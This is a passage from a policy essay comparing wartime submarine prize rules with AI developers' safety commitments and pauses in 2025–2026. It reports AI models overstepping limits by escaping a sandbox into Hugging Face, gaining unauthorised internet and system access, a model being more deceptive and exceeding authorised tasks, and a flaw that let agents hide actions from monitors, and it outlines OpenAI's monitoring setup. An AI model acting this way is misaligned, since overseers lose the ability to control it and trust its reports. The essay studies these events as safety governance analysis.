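Under that version, Anthropic reaches the threshold if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also reaches the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling of the rate of progress, provided that automated research is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress. In July 2026 Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools.

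On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said publicly that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met the threshold.

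In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside nonprofit evaluator METR had already judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against the required 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed the threshold by then.

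The declaration didn't by itself oblige Anthropic to delay anything. Appendix A also requires evidence about competitors, and Anthropic didn't name the future models it had in mind or say when it expected them. The declaration immediately made Anthropic's own plan for that threshold apply, and the company said it was still "evaluating the implications".

### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic bases the change on what it calls a collective action problem. Its argument has four steps:

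1. The total risk from AI depends on what all the leading developers do.
2. If one of them pauses to improve its safeguards and the others carry on without strong ones, the least careful developers set the pace.
3. The developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public in other ways.
4. Pausing alone could therefore leave the world less safe.

Anthropic changed its policy in anticipation of a rival exploiting a pause. It wrote in February 2026 that "this situation has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for, and version 3.4 of the policy still includes that sentence. The American order of December 1941 likewise abandoned the prize rules before Japan had any chance to exploit them. But the US Navy stopped following its rule at once, whereas Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and withdrew a promise about future ones.

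The third step is the most open to dispute, because it depends on how long a pause would last and how far ahead the company was when the pause began. A leader that stopped for a month might lose little. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had in mind a pause that could last years. He thought Anthropic's models might well reach the higher thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to protect them from state hackers by then without stopping development or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be much the same.

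In Karnofsky's argument, stopping state hackers is difficult whatever rivals do, but rivals determine how much Anthropic would lose during the years it took to build the defences.

Karnofsky also argued that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement. As Williams and Freund explain, the company had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. A decision made just before the change shows why this was a concern. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to make a detailed safety case once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached that point, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming hard and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. Two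 weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold.

A unilateral pause might also persuade others to act. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and that a published report admitting to unacceptable risk wouldn't have the same effect. Karnofsky doubted that a pause would alert others to the danger. He expected the evidence of danger to stay ambiguous for a long time and feared that a pause in that period would look like a false alarm.

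Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to support it on balance. They saw three options for Anthropic:

- Keep the promise and actually pause, which would mean falling behind.
- Keep it but use the exception for rivals when the time came, which would give Anthropic a reason to understate how much risk its own models added.
- Drop it openly and offer more transparency in return.

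They preferred the third, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They still worried that the company would now be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that others would use its example as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also thought Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or a board vote before releasing models above a certain capability level. A competitor couldn't do much to make a board vote more burdensome, so the collective action argument is a poor reason for leaving it out.

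Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since argued for slowing AI development but not stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), he called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", and said that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. He hopes for a "race to the top", in which responsible practices attract staff and customers, so competitors copy them. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies usually become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

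If Amodei is right, some safeguards benefit the developer that keeps them, which gives rivals less opportunity to exploit it. But his evidence comes from recruitment at his own company, and he concedes that commercial competition also creates pressure against safeguards. He thinks the strategy works best for the leading company, but acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

### Did Anthropic break its promise?

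Mowshowitz argues that it did. He thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word, and doesn't think it should pause just because it once said it would. But he writes that people relied on the earlier promises, and that breaking them makes it harder for companies and governments to trust each other later.

His best evidence is how Anthropic's employees described the policy. When a critic complained that it was unclear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read the document. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls more than a dozen occasions on which employees told him that the policy bound the company. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state hackers. Habryka also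 thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he objects that the company made the promise and benefited from it.

The main defence is that the promise was never unconditional. Anthropic could always revise the policy, which included an exception for rivals from the start. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that its commitment was stricter, but he objects to treating every loosening of the policy as dishonourable.

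The earlier exceptions, however, were much narrower than the new policy. The first covered only an extreme emergency. The second, which Mowshowitz quotes, applied only if another developer had reached the threshold first, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. That developer also had to pose a serious risk to the world, so that Anthropic would add little to that risk by lowering its own safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

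Williams and Freund describe the difference as a change of baseline. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and promises to raise them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. When the evidence about competitors is unclear, the old policy favoured keeping the strong safeguards, while the new one favours carrying on without them.

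Mowshowitz slightly overstates the change when he writes that Anthropic is now willing to cross dangerous thresholds first unless others have made explicit commitments. Appendix A requires Anthropic to delay if it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, regardless of what others have promised. But he is right that Anthropic no longer has to wait for a rival to cross a threshold before it proceeds with weaker safeguards than it once promised. The old exception therefore weakens the charge that Anthropic broke a promise, but does not refute it. The charge is strongest for people who relied on the first version of the policy, because almost no ordinary competitor would have triggered that version's exception.

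### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has an exception much like the one in Anthropic's second version. Under the April 2025 edition, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but only if it:

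- rigorously confirms that the rival's action has changed the risks
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment
- judges that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

These conditions deal with some of the problems that made the prize rules fragile. A false rumour about a competitor isn't enough to justify weaker safeguards, and the last condition stops OpenAI from lowering its safeguards all the way to a reckless rival's level. But the weaker the rival's safeguards are, the further OpenAI could lower its own. The framework also leaves OpenAI to judge whether it has met the conditions. In August 2026 the company announced that it would rewrite its safety rules, so it may change or drop the clause.

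In its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind argued that some safeguards do much less good unless all developers of comparably dangerous systems use them. It recommended these safeguards to the whole industry, and warned that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it didn't tie this to a particular act by a rival, so a competitor's failure to adopt similar measures could be enough. Anthropic came close to adopting the same position a year later.

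Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published the same month, made the comparison part of the threshold itself. Meta committed to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios and Meta couldn't reduce the danger enough. A model is less likely to meet that test if people could already do the same thing with a competitor's system. A rival's release could therefore free Meta from a restriction without Meta changing its policy or invoking an exception.

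These differences affect whether outsiders would notice a company using its exception. OpenAI promised to announce an adjustment, and Anthropic has to publish its comparison with competitors if that comparison helped justify going ahead. Meta could conclude that a model fell below the threshold. Any developer could do the same if its tests were ambiguous, so readers can't tell from the texts alone whether a company has ever weakened a safeguard because of a rival.

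## What happened when AI developers held back, 2025–2026

The table lists the main occasions in 2026 on which AI developers chose to hold something back.

| When | Developer | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Anthropic | Two military uses of its model Claude | Indefinitely |
| Summer | Anthropic | Some risky training and testing of unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some training |
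| August | OpenAI | Part of the training of its newest models | Two weeks, longer for its largest run |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI released a later model in November instead |
| October | Moonshot | Cyberattack material in the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Permanently, for that model |
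| November | Anthropic | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks |
| From November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days after training |

None of these cases shows any public sign that a competitor deliberately made holding back more damaging to another developer, as Britain did when it armed merchant ships. It is harder to rule out that competitors overtook developers that held back.

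### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025, Anthropic won a contract with the US Department of Defense, and Claude became the first frontier model cleared for the government's classified networks, according to an analysis from Fudan University. Anthropic prohibited the government from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or building it into fully autonomous weapons.

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to allow these uses, and the company refused. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems. President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company. On 28 August, a federal judge ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for exercising its right to free speech,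 and permanently barred the government from enforcing the blacklisting. In mid-September, a second case was still pending before a federal appeals court in Washington.

Anthropic's refusal to allow two uses put all of its federal business at risk for about half a year, including work that nobody objected to. A competitor that accepted the Pentagon's terms could bid for that work without having done anything to start the dispute. That would be overtaking, since the deliberate pressure came from the customer rather than the competitor. In 2026 the US government punished a company for keeping its own rule, whereas its threats in 1916 had given Germany a reason to keep the prize rules.

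The refusal may also have won Anthropic some customers. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, citing Axios, reports that the company's app surged to the top of Apple's App Store download charts in the following days. But downloads of a free app bring in little money by themselves. Most safety measures also attract much less attention than a public fight over surveillance and weapons, so few people will choose a chatbot because its maker has improved the security of its model weights.

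Voss links the dispute to Anthropic's weakening of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, and sees competitive pressure behind both. But Anthropic responded differently in the two cases. It loosened a promise that might have made it fall behind other developers, but kept two restrictions after losing a major customer over them.

The government also forced developers to hold back. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models had been unavailable for several weeks while the company complied with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because officials found it had similar capabilities. OpenAI could sell its existing models while Anthropic's newest ones were suspended, but it couldn't freely sell a similarly capable one. A rival gains much less from another developer's delay when a regulator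 applies the same limit to every developer that reaches a given capability.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox, a closed test environment, and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models on research tasks that let them execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then checked each task before restarting it. On 7 August it concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack capability, at which its framework required safeguards even during development.

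OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed a partial pause. For two weeks the company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI wrote that its stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't quantify either.

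This comes close to an if-then commitment working as intended, because OpenAI slowed down when evidence of a dangerous capability appeared before the safeguards were ready. It didn't invoke its exception for rivals, although its closest rival appeared to be carrying on. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, four days earlier, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

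Anthropic had also paused some work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes what the company disclosed on 1 September. After its models gained unauthorised access in three incidents during tests, it had suspended outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests of them. It had also stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks, and some of that training was still on hold. About 150 product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams had stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security standards before returning to its old job.

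Both companies were therefore slowing down at roughly the same time, but for two weeks the public, and perhaps OpenAI, did not know that Anthropic was. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can keep pacing only if each sees soon enough what the other is doing. OpenAI held back without that assurance, which suggests it had reasons to pause regardless of what Anthropic did.

The August pause delayed Astra only briefly. OpenAI had launched it as GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). So many people used it that OpenAI ran short of computing power and temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. With more demand than it could serve, OpenAI probably didn't lose many customers by waiting a few weeks, though it may have missed out on revenue from an earlier launch.

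The second pause was shorter but broader. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the pause the company set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. The pause therefore also benefited users of other companies' software.

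OpenAI also gave up a planned release that autumn. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October but fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited about a month longer than planned for an upgrade and could still buy GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

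OpenAI gave up less than it seems by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Businesses don't want an agent that misleads them or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI might have lost customers by releasing it. The two training pauses are better evidence of restraint that put a developer at a disadvantage, because they delayed work that no customer could yet see.

### Monitoring and the removal of training data

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also began using much more computing power to monitor its models. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

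By November, OpenAI could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt it, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The 35 seconds begin only after a person or an automated system has decided that the job should stop.

OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used for the inference it covers, meaning the running of a model as opposed to the calculations that update its weights. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, calls this "a fifth of the machine, spent watching the machine", but the monitoring adds a smaller percentage to OpenAI's total computing use. If monitored inference took up a quarter of that total, for example, the monitoring would add about 5% to it. The added computing power also varies a good deal from one kind of work to another.

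This compliance overhead is fixed, so a competitor couldn't increase it. But a competitor that did no monitoring could do the same work with about a sixth less computing power (100 units where OpenAI needed 120), which would help it in a close race. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI said it wouldn't charge customers for the overhead, so the overhead doesn't directly give them a reason to switch to a cheaper rival.

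Going without monitoring can also delay a developer's research. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained. The company then lost weeks of research to pauses and repairs. But monitoring doesn't guarantee that staff will catch the next incident. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and the research group Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't checked the fixes, Reuters reported.

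The Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it would otherwise have made.

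A rival couldn't increase that loss, but it could offer a model that was better at hacking by leaving such material in its training data. There is no evidence that any rival gained customers this way. In early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led an independent ranking of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). The safety benefit may also be small, because a model that scores 81% is still good at hacking, and people who download it can train it further on the omitted material.

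### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. The company had decided that it first needed better alignment and better security for the model's weights. Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the decision. He said the delay could be longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

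Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to safety projects, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). It postponed full internal use of one frontier model and, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), paused the general release of new advanced models. The delay also gave it time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

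In February, Anthropic had withdrawn its general promise to pause whenever its safeguards weren't ready. Nine months later it did more or less what that promise would have required. Its current policy obliges it to delay only if it has a clear lead or its competitors have strong safeguards, and Amodei didn't claim that either was true. A developer can therefore hold back without having promised to. But it can also resume whenever it likes, so competitors can't rely on its restraint when they plan their own.

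Amodei's essay argues that the danger from AI depends on how carefully developers train, test and guard their models, and that they need time to do this well. He calls the present "this most treacherous stretch of the journey". He still opposes stopping, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, a claim that is hard for outsiders to check.

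*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial". He reasoned that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If an American rival were three months behind, a six-week delay would use up about half of Anthropic's lead. If a Chinese developer were 6 to 12 months behind, it would use up between an eighth and a quarter.

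Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates a much smaller effect on safety. His group, the AI Futures Project, models how quickly AI might automate its own development. In its median estimate, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues meanwhile. He thinks the model slightly understates the effect.

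Amodei and Lifland could both be right, since a product can arrive six weeks late even if the research behind it has barely slowed. Anthropic would then have accepted a real commercial cost for a very small delay in dangerous capabilities. But it delayed the product mainly to improve security and alignment, which Lifland's estimate doesn't measure.

Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given up anything. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might simply have finished pretraining one group of models and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR independently assess its models and safety practices, so outsiders may eventually settle the question.

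Investors didn't punish Anthropic for the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares, listed only 11 days earlier, rose about 8% on the news, to $98.85 in early trading. But one morning's rise is weak evidence that investors liked the delay, because the shares were already moving a lot for other reasons. They had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, and must have recovered to about $91.50 before trading began that day.

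### Is a 14-day wait trivial?

Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. The delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps to build a better one. During that time, the company can still use its older models for that research and the new model for other work, so it gives up only the extra help the new model would have provided.

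That loss will grow as models do more of the research. Anthropic loses little by setting aside a new model for two weeks if it is only slightly more useful than the last one, but if the model could double the pace of research, Anthropic would lose up to two weeks of extra progress. A competitor that used its own new models at once would gain that much on Anthropic with each generation, even without knowing about Anthropic's rule or trying to exploit it.

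The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day wait far too short. Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a system that Anthropic can no longer stop. Even if nobody made any progress during the waits, six of them would add only 84 days. He thinks six generations may be a gross overestimate.

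Amodei suggested that the law should at first require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. He thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay or avoid doing so.

Lifland's group estimated what each wait would achieve if a developer kept to it throughout the period of rapid self-improvement:

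| Restraint | Median delay until AI fully automates AI research | Median delay until AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates are very uncertain, but they support Häggström's view that 14 days would gain little time. They also suggest that the wait, if Anthropic keeps it up, would postpone dangerous capabilities for longer than the six-week delay in pretraining, which got more press coverage. Lifland calls the wait "non-negligible" and sees some value in practising the technique, although he wants much longer waits and an international agreement to slow down.

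Häggström's wider argument, that Anthropic should stop altogether even if nobody else does, depends on what competitors would do. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defending Anthropic, supposed that things had an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic led and a 60% chance if someone else did. On those numbers, stopping alone lowers the chance to 60% unless it changes what others do. If a stop by every developer would raise the chance to 95%, stopping alone would be the better choice only if it had more than a 57% chance of getting the others to stop too.

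All of these numbers are invented, and small changes to them can change the answer. If Anthropic were only slightly safer than its competitors, with a 65% chance of a good outcome, a 14% chance of persuading them would be enough. The disagreement depends on how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals and whether its example would persuade them, both of which are hard to measure. A 14-day wait avoids most of this problem because Anthropic gives up so little of its position, but for the same reason it does little to slow the danger.

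### What rivals did in the meantime

Competitors released models around the time of these pauses. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (a report on the model's abilities and risks) in September, the month OpenAI's second pause began. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, while Anthropic was holding back its next pretraining run. But developers prepare such releases for months, so the timing doesn't show that either company gained from the other's pause. A delay in pretraining mainly affects models due the following year, so any loss to Anthropic is unlikely to be visible before 2027.

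OpenAI says its decision to pause hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it while asking other developers to accept common limits, which gave it a reason to stress what it lost by acting alone. Nobody has shown that either OpenAI pause led customers to switch to a competitor or gave Anthropic or Google a technical lead.

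The two companies' slowdowns also partly offset each other. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in the summer and its most advanced training for 11 days in the autumn. Anthropic restricted some training for several weeks in the summer and then put off pretraining for six weeks. These periods aren't directly comparable because they covered different work, but neither company continued at full speed while the other stopped completely. 2026 is therefore a poor test of what happens to a developer that holds back alone for a long time.

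Some developers also accuse rivals of training on their models' outputs. That would be deliberate exploitation of access to the models, not of a pause.

### Pressure from outside the race

These companies were under pressure to compete, but in the autumn of 2026 they also faced several pressures towards restraint. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, writes that calls for a slowdown had grown stronger after a series of incidents in which models appeared to evade human instructions. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Nolan describes growing criticism of Anthropic from the AI safety community, which had once been its closest ally.

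Political conditions also favoured restraint. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic announced its delay shortly before a change in the balance of power in Washington, as demands for new restrictions on AI were growing. A developer that expects regulation may hold back to try to influence it, or to avoid an incident that would lead to harsher rules. Public alarm can thus do part of what neutral opinion did for the prize rules, by making restraint more valuable to the side that practises it. As with neutral opinion, this incentive weakens once the public and politicians stop paying attention.

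Both of OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's summer pause followed security failures, but Amodei said Anthropic's November delay was proactive. If he is right, the delay is stronger evidence that a developer will hold back without an emergency, although the decision came only a few months after Anthropic's own incidents and while its main rival was visibly having trouble with safety.

Developers also compete for staff. OpenAI's head of safety systems and several others who worked on safety or ethics left shortly before its August pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without the pause. He expected the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to check that its own models are aligned.

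## Which AI safety commitments share the weakness of the prize rules

A submarine commander was in danger while obeying the prize rules, and the enemy could increase that danger or disguise a warship as a protected ship. Governments often disagreed about breaches, only a powerful neutral could punish them during the war, and one misjudgement could kill the whole crew. An AI safety commitment with most of these features should be fragile for the same reason. One with few of them may still fail, but probably not because a rival exploited it.

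The table restates these features as six questions and gives answers for eight kinds of commitment. The answers are judgements about a leading developer's position in late 2026.

| Commitment | Is it costly at the moment of acting? | Can a rival raise the cost or profit from it? | Can anyone pose as what it protects? | Is a breach visible? | Who can punish a breach? | Could one loss be ruinous? |
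|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Powerful neutrals | Yes |
| Open-ended training pause | Yes | Yes | Hardly | To insiders | Staff, customers | Yes, if it lasts |
| Withheld release | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Partly | Staff, customers | Unlikely |
| Limits on military use | Yes | Yes | Yes, the customer | Rarely | Staff, customers | Unlikely |
| Misuse safeguards | A little | A little | Yes | Mostly | Customers, courts | Unlikely |
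| Security of model weights | Yes | Yes, but attacks also make it more worthwhile | Yes, as staff | Rarely | Thieves, in effect | Yes, from breaking it |
| Publishing incidents and tests | A little | A little | No | Yes | Press, regulators | Unlikely |
| Access for outside evaluators | Some | A little | Yes | If evaluators may speak | Press, staff | Unlikely |
| Not penalising written reasoning | Very little | Hardly | No | To insiders | The breaker harms itself | No |

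### An open-ended pause

A developer might promise to stop training more capable models until it can show they are safe, however long that takes and whatever its competitors do. Anthropic made a promise much like this in 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026.

Such a pause does the developer little harm at first, because it can go on selling its existing models, but its position gets worse every month. If it leads by three months and its closest rival gains a month for every month of the pause, the lead is gone after three months. If half of its research continues and the rival gains only half as fast, the lead lasts six months. A two-year pause would leave the developer 21 months behind in the first case and nine in the second.

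The rival profits even if it doesn't know about the pause. But it may not be able to deliberately make the pause much more damaging. Britain could arm an unarmed steamer, but a competitor that already develops as fast as it can can't go much faster in response to a pause. It could still recruit the paused company's researchers or try to win its customers.

Outsiders can see which models a company sells but not which ones it is training. Anthropic suspended some of its training in the summer of 2026 before the public knew about it, and a company could resume training just as secretly. Its own staff are most likely to notice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lets employees report breaches anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and provides for an outside check of the company's procedures about once a year. But these measures can only enforce the policy's current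 commitments, and the company can change the policy.

Competitors also have no good way to punish a developer that breaks a unilateral commitment to pause. They could drop a promise of their own in response, but they may not have made one, since a unilateral pause doesn't require it.

A wait with no end date is risky because neither the company nor its investors can work out the worst case, though a month's wait wouldn't ruin a leading developer. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research is exploitable in the same way, but the company knows in advance roughly how much it can lose each time.

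Some promises fall between the two. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should not continue any frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation. If the evidence is good, the delay lasts only as long as the write-up takes, but if it is bad, the developer has to stop until it finds a solution, which makes the pause open-ended. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", so it hasn't taken on that risk yet.

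### Releases, military limits and misuse safeguards

A developer that withholds a finished model can lose customers to a competitor that releases a similar one. But its research continues, and it can usually keep selling its previous model, as OpenAI did after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The loss is smaller and easier to estimate than the loss from a long pause.

Withholding a release also achieves less if serious risks arise before it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. It points out that tests of the finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

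When a developer limits military use of its models, a competitor can take the contract, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed. The customer can also disguise a forbidden use as a permitted one, and few outsiders could check this on a classified network. The developer would normally lose only that customer's business, but a government can increase the loss by pressuring other buyers.

The burden of misuse safeguards is mostly fixed. Filters use computing power and sometimes turn away honest users, who can go to a competitor with looser filters. People posing as legitimate users are a bigger problem. Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse include filter exemptions for trusted users, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists a trusted-access programme called Fairwind among its safety measures. These exemptions let genuine specialists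 work, but they also give other people a reason to pretend to be specialists.

An impostor would most likely be a criminal or a spy, not a rival developer. Impostors could still harm honest people much as Q-ships harmed honest steamers. A developer that caught one would probably tighten its checks on everyone, and some real researchers would lose access.

### Security of model weights

Strong security slows research because fewer employees can reach the model and each change needs more checks. A rival, or a state that supports one, can slow the research further by trying harder to steal the weights. Weight security therefore looks much like the prize rules on the first two questions, but unlike them, it protects the developer whose research it slows.

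Let *a* be the chance that someone seriously tries to steal the weights in a given year, and *s* the amount by which security lowers the thief's chance of success. Let *V* be what the theft would cost the developer, and *c* what the security costs. The security is worth buying if

*a* × *s* × *V* ≥ *c*.

With invented values of *V* = 100, *s* = 0.5 and *c* = 5, the security pays for itself if the chance of an attempt is at least 10%. If that chance rises to 20%, the security prevents an expected loss of 10, twice its cost. More attempts at theft therefore give a developer a stronger reason to keep its promise, whereas every additional decoy in the earlier model of a submarine and a steamer made compliance less attractive.

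A more skilful attacker can weaken this incentive. If the same spending lowers the thief's chance of success by only 0.1, it is worthwhile only if the chance of an attempt is at least 50%. Against the most capable state hackers, spending may achieve very little, and a developer could fail to keep a promise to stop them even if it had no competitors.

A self-interested developer also ignores harm to other people. Suppose an attempt to steal its model weights is 10% likely, security lowers the chance that the attempt succeeds by 10 percentage points, and a theft would cost the developer 100 and the public another 900. The security would prevent an expected loss of 10, but only 1 of that would be the developer's, so the developer wouldn't buy it at a price of 5. It would protect its weights enough for its own business but less than the public needs.

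A competitor can change how much this gap matters without attacking anyone. If the competitor publishes the weights of a comparable model, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a thief who wants only that level of ability can download that model instead of stealing one. Guarding a similar model then protects the public less, although its developer still has trade secrets to protect.

Anthropic also takes account of competitors in its advice on security. It recommends that developers of models that could automate AI research defend themselves against the strongest plausible attackers who are outside a credible, industry-wide safety regime. Developers inside the regime wouldn't have to treat each other as threats to their model weights. If that is right, they need less security when a rival joins and more when a hostile rival stays out.

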